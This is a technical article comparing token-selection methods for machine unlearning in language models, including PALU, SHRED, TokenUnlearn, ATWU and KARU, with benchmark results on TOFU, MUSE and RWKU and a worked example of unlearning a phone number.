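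Flattening covers many candidates because probability taken from the true token moves to the other tokens. Suppose the original model gives "Carrie" 0.90 and a rival title 0.05. Gradient ascent on "Carrie" doesn't directly change the ratios among the other tokens, so once the probability of "Carrie" falls to zero, the rival has 0.05/0.10, or 0.50. If the rival is a variant of the right answer, the model has kept the fact even though it no longer produces "Carrie". Flattening lowers the probabilities of both "Carrie" and the rival.

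Fully meeting this target, though, would lower the top 5,000 logits too far. The token ranked 5,001st normally has a logit well above the vocabulary's average, so if the top 5,000 all reached that average, the most likely token would be one the model had previously ranked below 5,000th. Training evidently stops short of this, since most published sample answers are sensible. But one PALU model wrote that an author's father "was a everybody's friend" where the forgotten answer was "florist", possibly because training lowered the logits too far.

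### Results and the length of the prefix

The table gives results for forgetting 5% of TOFU. Forget quality is the p-value from the comparison with the retrained model, and utility combines scores on retained authors, real authors and world facts. TPO (targeted preference optimization) trains on whole sensitive spans.

| | Forget quality, Llama-2-7B | Utility | Forget quality, Llama-3.1-8B | Utility |
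|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.627 | 1.00 | 0.632 |
| NPO | 0.63 | 0.592 | 0.63 | 0.601 |
| TPO | 0.63 | 0.586 | 0.72 | 0.592 |
| PALU | 0.71 | 0.624 | 0.92 | 0.616 |

PALU's utility is impressive, almost matching the retrained model's on Llama-2-7B. Its lead in forget quality is smaller than it looks. With 200 questions, p-values of 0.71 and 0.63 correspond to largest gaps of about 0.070 and 0.075 between the score distributions of the unlearned and retrained models, so the lead is one question. On Llama-3.1-8B, PALU leads TPO by about three questions.

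PALU also affects more than the sensitive tokens it targets. Exact memorisation, the share of answer tokens that a model ranks first under teacher forcing, fell from 99.9% to 59.4% on Llama-2-7B. Getting every sensitive token wrong would explain only about 27.5 points of that fall. At least about 13 points must therefore come from ordinary words, which the KL penalty was supposed to protect. Some of this loss may be desirable, since the retrained model, which wasn't trained on the exact wording, scores only 66.7%. Still, a KL curve for PALU would probably not be flat on tokens outside the facts.

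Zhai and colleagues also varied the number of tokens trained. Each cell gives forget quality, then utility.

| Tokens trained | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Three at random | 0.11 / 0.603 | – |
| First 1 of each span | – | 0.25 / 0.569 |
| First 3 | 0.71 / 0.624 | 0.50 / 0.572 |
| First 5 | – | 0.58 / 0.572 |
| All | 0.63 / 0.609 | 0.58 / 0.567 |

Position clearly matters, since training on three random tokens works badly. At 7B, training on the first three tokens of the sensitive span works better than training on the whole span, but at 13B, training on the first five or the whole span leads to slightly better forgetting. These results suggest that training past the first few tokens of a fact makes little difference on TOFU. However, TOFU is poorly suited to detecting a difference, because most of its sensitive spans are only two to six tokens long, so the first three tokens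 already cover at least half of them.

### Another wording, or a start already supplied

A token's probability depends on the text before it, and PALU's loss covers "Carrie" only after the words of the training answer. "Carrie" after "King broke through in 1974 with" is a separate prediction, which the training affects only through shared weights. Blocking a fact's first token in the training answer may therefore not block it everywhere, as the case for PALU assumes it does.

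Zhai and colleagues measured this indirectly. Forget quality uses a paraphrase of the correct answer, and MUSE tests question answering about the forgotten texts as well as recitation. On MUSE's books, PALU moved the recitation score 93% of the way from the original model's score to the retrained model's, and moved the question-answering score slightly past the retrained model's. On the news data, it closed 82% of the gap for recitation but only 63% for question answering, so it removed less of the model's ability to answer questions about the texts than of its ability to recite them. The score on questions about retained news also fell, from 0.56 to 0.47.

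In an outside test, Xu and colleagues ran PALU on RWKU with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured how much the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones. Overlap fell from 85.6 to 45.8 on fill-in-the-blank items, from 70.3 to 32.7 on questions and from 74.7 to 35.6 on adversarial prompts. Forgetting therefore extended to all three formats, but about half of the original overlap remained in each. In the same comparison, NPO caused more forgetting but also removed more of the knowledge the model was meant to keep.

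One of PALU's sample answers shows how part of a fact can survive unlearning. The answer to be forgotten listed an author's influences as "Nicholas Sparks and Nora Roberts", and the unlearned model wrote "Barbara Cartland and Nicholas". The name moved from first to second in the list, where the preceding words differ from those in training. This is only one example, and Sparks is a famous novelist whom the model already knew from pretraining.

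Zhai and colleagues report no test in which the context already contains the initiating tokens. MUSE's recitation test comes closest, because it gives the model the start of a passage and lets it continue. However, each later fact in the passage has its own initiating tokens, which the model must still produce itself. A harder test would supply the first tokens of the fact being tested.

PALU's loss doesn't directly lower the probabilities of tokens after the ones it trains on. This is mostly harmless for a person's name, but it could defeat the purpose of unlearning a phone number. In a model that splits numbers into single digits, as Llama-2 does, three trained tokens cover only a three-digit area code. Anyone could guess the area code, and the model might then complete the private digits as readily as before.

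### Finding the knowledge tokens

Training on every token of the fact would remove this weakness if the method can find those tokens. The available rules select tokens by probability, dependence on the question, conflict with the retain set, or a list of names.

SHRED, by Hu and colleagues, scores the forget text with the original model and selects the least probable half of its tokens. It excludes the question, or the first tokens of a document, where a low probability only means that the model has too little context. The training target at a selected position is the original distribution with the true token removed and the rest rescaled. At unselected positions, the target is the original distribution unchanged. SHRED then minimises KL(target ‖ model) over the top-k tokens at both kinds of position, so the unselected positions replace a retain set. A variant for paraphrases also removes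 the most probable alternatives, up to 90% of the total probability.

When Hu and colleagues used SHRED to forget 10% of TOFU, the average probability of the true answers fell to 0.055, with a utility of 0.637. NPO with a retain set reached a probability of 0.294 and a utility of 0.557. Selecting half to three quarters of the tokens gave a better balance than selecting all of them. Sensitive tokens make up about 28% of the answers in this forget set, so even when SHRED selects only half the tokens, at least two in five of those it suppresses must be ordinary words. On MUSE's news data, SHRED matched the retrained model on recitation but scored 0.39 on retained knowledge, compared with 0.55 for the retrained model.

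TokenUnlearn, the method in *Unlearning What Matters*, looks for tokens that depend on the question. It hides the nouns in the question and measures how far the log-probability of each true answer token moves. After rescaling this shift and the entropy at the same position to run from 0 to 1, it computes

score = 0.7 × shift + 0.3 × entropy

and selects the top 20% of tokens in each example. The forget loss can be an existing one, such as NPO or gradient ascent, applied to the selected tokens only. A KL retain loss with a weight of 0.1 completes the objective.

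The main result uses extraction strength, a measure suited to testing how deep unlearning goes. It is 1 minus the smallest share of the answer that the model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. For the seven-word answer about King, a model changed only at "Stephen" needs one word and scores 6/7, or 0.86. A model changed only at "Carrie" needs all seven and scores 0. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, ordinary NPO reduced extraction strength on the forget set from 0.81 to 0.21, while applying NPO only to the selected tokens reduced it to 0.08. On the retain set, extraction strength fell from 0.84 to 0.66 with the selective version and to 0.47 with ordinary NPO.

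The selection rule could select the wrong tokens when an answer repeats the question. With "Stephen King" hidden in the question, the model can no longer predict "Stephen" at the start of the answer, but it can still predict "Carrie" from the answer's earlier words. The rule would then select the opening and might skip the fact, which would make the unlearning shallow. The low extraction strength suggests that this doesn't usually happen on TOFU. *Unlearning What Matters* leaves adversarial probing and relearning attacks to future work.

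*Learning What to Forget* (June 2026) takes its criterion from the retain set. A model can't unlearn "published" after "first" without getting worse at sentences about other novelists, but it can unlearn "Carrie" there at little cost. The tokens to forget are those that the model can stop predicting while still doing well on the retain set. Checking this exactly would take a separate training run for every token. The paper's method, alternating token-weighted unlearning (ATWU), instead trains a small linear scorer alongside the model. The scorer turns each token's internal vector into a weight g between 0 and 1, and the forget loss for that token is

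g · p^(βg) · ln p

where p is the probability of the true token and β is a positive constant. Further terms push the weights toward 0 or 1 and hold their average near a chosen budget, and an ordinary retain loss protects the other text. Training alternates between the model and the scorer. Since the loss is lower where p has already fallen, the scorer tends to favour tokens that the model has managed to suppress, and the retain loss keeps filler from becoming one of them.

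The learned weights agreed with reference labels on TOFU better than any competing rule. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, they scored 75, and the best alternatives scored 67 to 68. Ranking the most probable tokens first scored 33, which implies that SHRED's opposite order would score about 67. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 10% of TOFU to forget, ATWU reduced the score on forgotten questions by 95.2%, taking the worst result over several paraphrases, and the score on retained questions by 3.5%. Results were worse on RWKU, which covers real people, where the reductions with Phi-3 Mini were 81.4% and 22.7%.

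KARU, whose effect on per-token KL came up earlier, relies on a list. Xu and colleagues run a named-entity recogniser over the forget set to collect names and similar terms. The model then writes replies, and each token earns a reward of its own:

- −1 if it belongs to the list of knowledge terms;
- +1 if it belongs to a refusal;
- 0 otherwise.

The signs are reversed for questions from the retain set. The reward comes from differentiating KL(unlearned ‖ retrained) at one position, which gives an ideal reward of ln(retrained probability / unlearned probability) for each token. With no retrained model available, KARU keeps only the sign. This justifies the −1, because a retrained model would make the fact less likely. The +1 has less support, because a retrained model might guess instead of refusing. KARU also adds a loss called logits flattening,

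−Σ H(next-token distribution at t)

where H is entropy and the sum covers the knowledge tokens in the model's own replies. It spreads the probability over more candidates, much as PALU's loss does.

In an ablation on RWKU with the GRPO algorithm, the token rewards accounted for most of the improvement in forgetting. Average overlap with the forgotten answers was 32.5 under RULE, 25.6 after adding the token rewards and 22.1 after also adding flattening. Flattening lowered the retained score from 70.4 to 65.3. Drawing more retain examples from those closest to the forget set raised that score to 71.1, while overlap rose only slightly, to 22.6.

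KARU's list is likely to miss facts that aren't names, such as a father's job as a florist. KARU, like RULE, also learns from the replies of a model already tuned to refuse, so "Carrie" may rarely appear in those replies and receive the −1.

### The right tokens with the wrong loss

Once the tokens are found, unlearning also requires a suitable loss. *Learning What to Forget* compares several combinations of token weights and losses on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, again with 10% of TOFU to forget. The table gives the percentage reduction in the score on forgotten and retained questions.

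| Tokens trained | Forget loss | Forgotten | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | Gradient ascent | 47.4 | 7.9 |
| Reference labels | Saturated | 90.2 | 3.9 |
| All tokens | Saturated | 50.0 | 8.5 |
| Learned weights | Gradient ascent | 31.0 | 3.8 |
| Learned weights | ATWU | 84.4 | 6.3 |

The saturated loss is p^β · ln p, where p is the token's probability, and it reaches its minimum at p = e^(−1/β). With β = 0.5, training stops pushing a token down once its probability reaches 0.135. Gradient ascent keeps pushing the probability down, even when it is applied only to the correct tokens. The saturated loss without token selection did about as well as gradient ascent with perfect selection. Only the combination of the saturated loss and token selection did much better.

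Measuring forgetting only on the training wording can overstate it. In the same paper, a version of UNDIAL that edits only nouns reduced extraction strength on the forget set from 0.71 to 0.05, close to ATWU's 0.04. Under paraphrased questions, however, it reduced the forget score by only 40.9%, compared with 84.4% for ATWU. Like PALU, it is a selective method whose forgetting weakens when the wording changes.

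### One sentence under three schemes

This example uses the sentence "Her number is 020 7946 0812" and treats each word or group of digits as one token. "Carrie" wouldn't show how the schemes differ, because its first token is the whole fact. We assume that training lowers the probability of every token it targets to 0.10 and leaves all the others unchanged. For simplicity, the prefix scheme trains one token of the fact. The table uses invented numbers and gives KL(unlearned ‖ original) with two outcomes at each position, the true token and everything else.

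| Token | Original probability | All tokens | Prefix only | Knowledge tokens only | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her | 0.95 | trained, 2.38 | held, 0 | held, 0 | 0 |
| number | 0.99 | trained, 3.82 | held, 0 | held, 0 | 0 |
| is | 0.99 | trained, 3.82 | held, 0 | held, 0 | 0 |
| 020 | 0.90 | trained, 1.76 | trained, 1.76 | trained, 1.76 | 1.03 |
| 7946 | 0.90 | trained, 1.76 | no loss, 0 | trained, 1.76 | 2.29 |
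| 0812 | 0.90 | trained, 1.76 | no loss, 0 | trained, 1.76 | 2.29 |

The last column assumes that a retrained model keeps the phrasing, gives the common area code 0.30 and gives each private group 0.001.

Training on all tokens produces a KL divergence curve that is high throughout and highest at words unrelated to the phone number, yet it would look best by a simple test of depth. Prefix-only training produces a single spike at the area code. Training on the knowledge tokens produces the curve closest to the retrained model's, which is flat over the phrasing, rises at the area code and stays high.

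The last two schemes differ when someone supplies "Her number is 020". The model trained only on the prefix completes the number correctly 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), while the one trained on all the knowledge tokens does so 1% of the time.

Real methods won't always produce such clean curves. SHRED would select exactly the three groups of digits here, because they are the least probable half of the sentence. But in a typical TOFU answer, the facts fill much less than half of the text, so SHRED's curve should also rise at some of the phrasing. KARU's curve should also spike at "Her", because KARU starts from refusal tuning and rewards refusals.

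### Choosing a scheme

For a short fact such as a title, prefix training and knowledge-token training select nearly the same positions, so the choice of loss probably matters more than the choice between them. For a person's name, using PALU's prefix is a reasonable way to train on fewer tokens, since any model can often predict the rest of the name from its start. Phone numbers, addresses and passwords need training on every token, because each part is private even to someone who knows the part before it.

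When the goal is to stop a model from reciting a passage, almost all of the passage's words are part of what it must forget, so setting a target at every position is easier to justify.

Token selection is also less useful when the aim is to remove a whole subject. Hu and colleagues point out that SHRED can't suppress a concept that never appears in the forget text, a problem that arises with WMDP's hazardous-knowledge questions. When *Unlearning What Matters* restricted NPO to selected tokens on Qwen-3-8B, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell only from 42.6% to 40.8%. The restriction mainly benefited general knowledge, raising MMLU accuracy from 57.1% to 61.6%.

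Which tokens to train on also depends on who controls the text before the fact. If only the model writes the reply, prefix training should stop most accidental leaks. But a user could still include part of the fact in a question, such as "Her number starts with 020. What is the rest?" Prefix training may not prevent this leak, so an operator should test it before relying on PALU for private data. If users can write the start of the reply, or if documents in the prompt may quote part of the fact, training should cover every knowledge token.

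People who hold the weights can start the model's answer with any text and can also fine-tune the model. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on 40 of TOFU's 400 forgotten questions. The average probability of the forgotten answers rose by 0.15 after SHRED and by 0.47 after NPO. It rose by 0.05 in the model retrained without the forgotten questions, so SHRED had probably left some of the suppressed knowledge in place.
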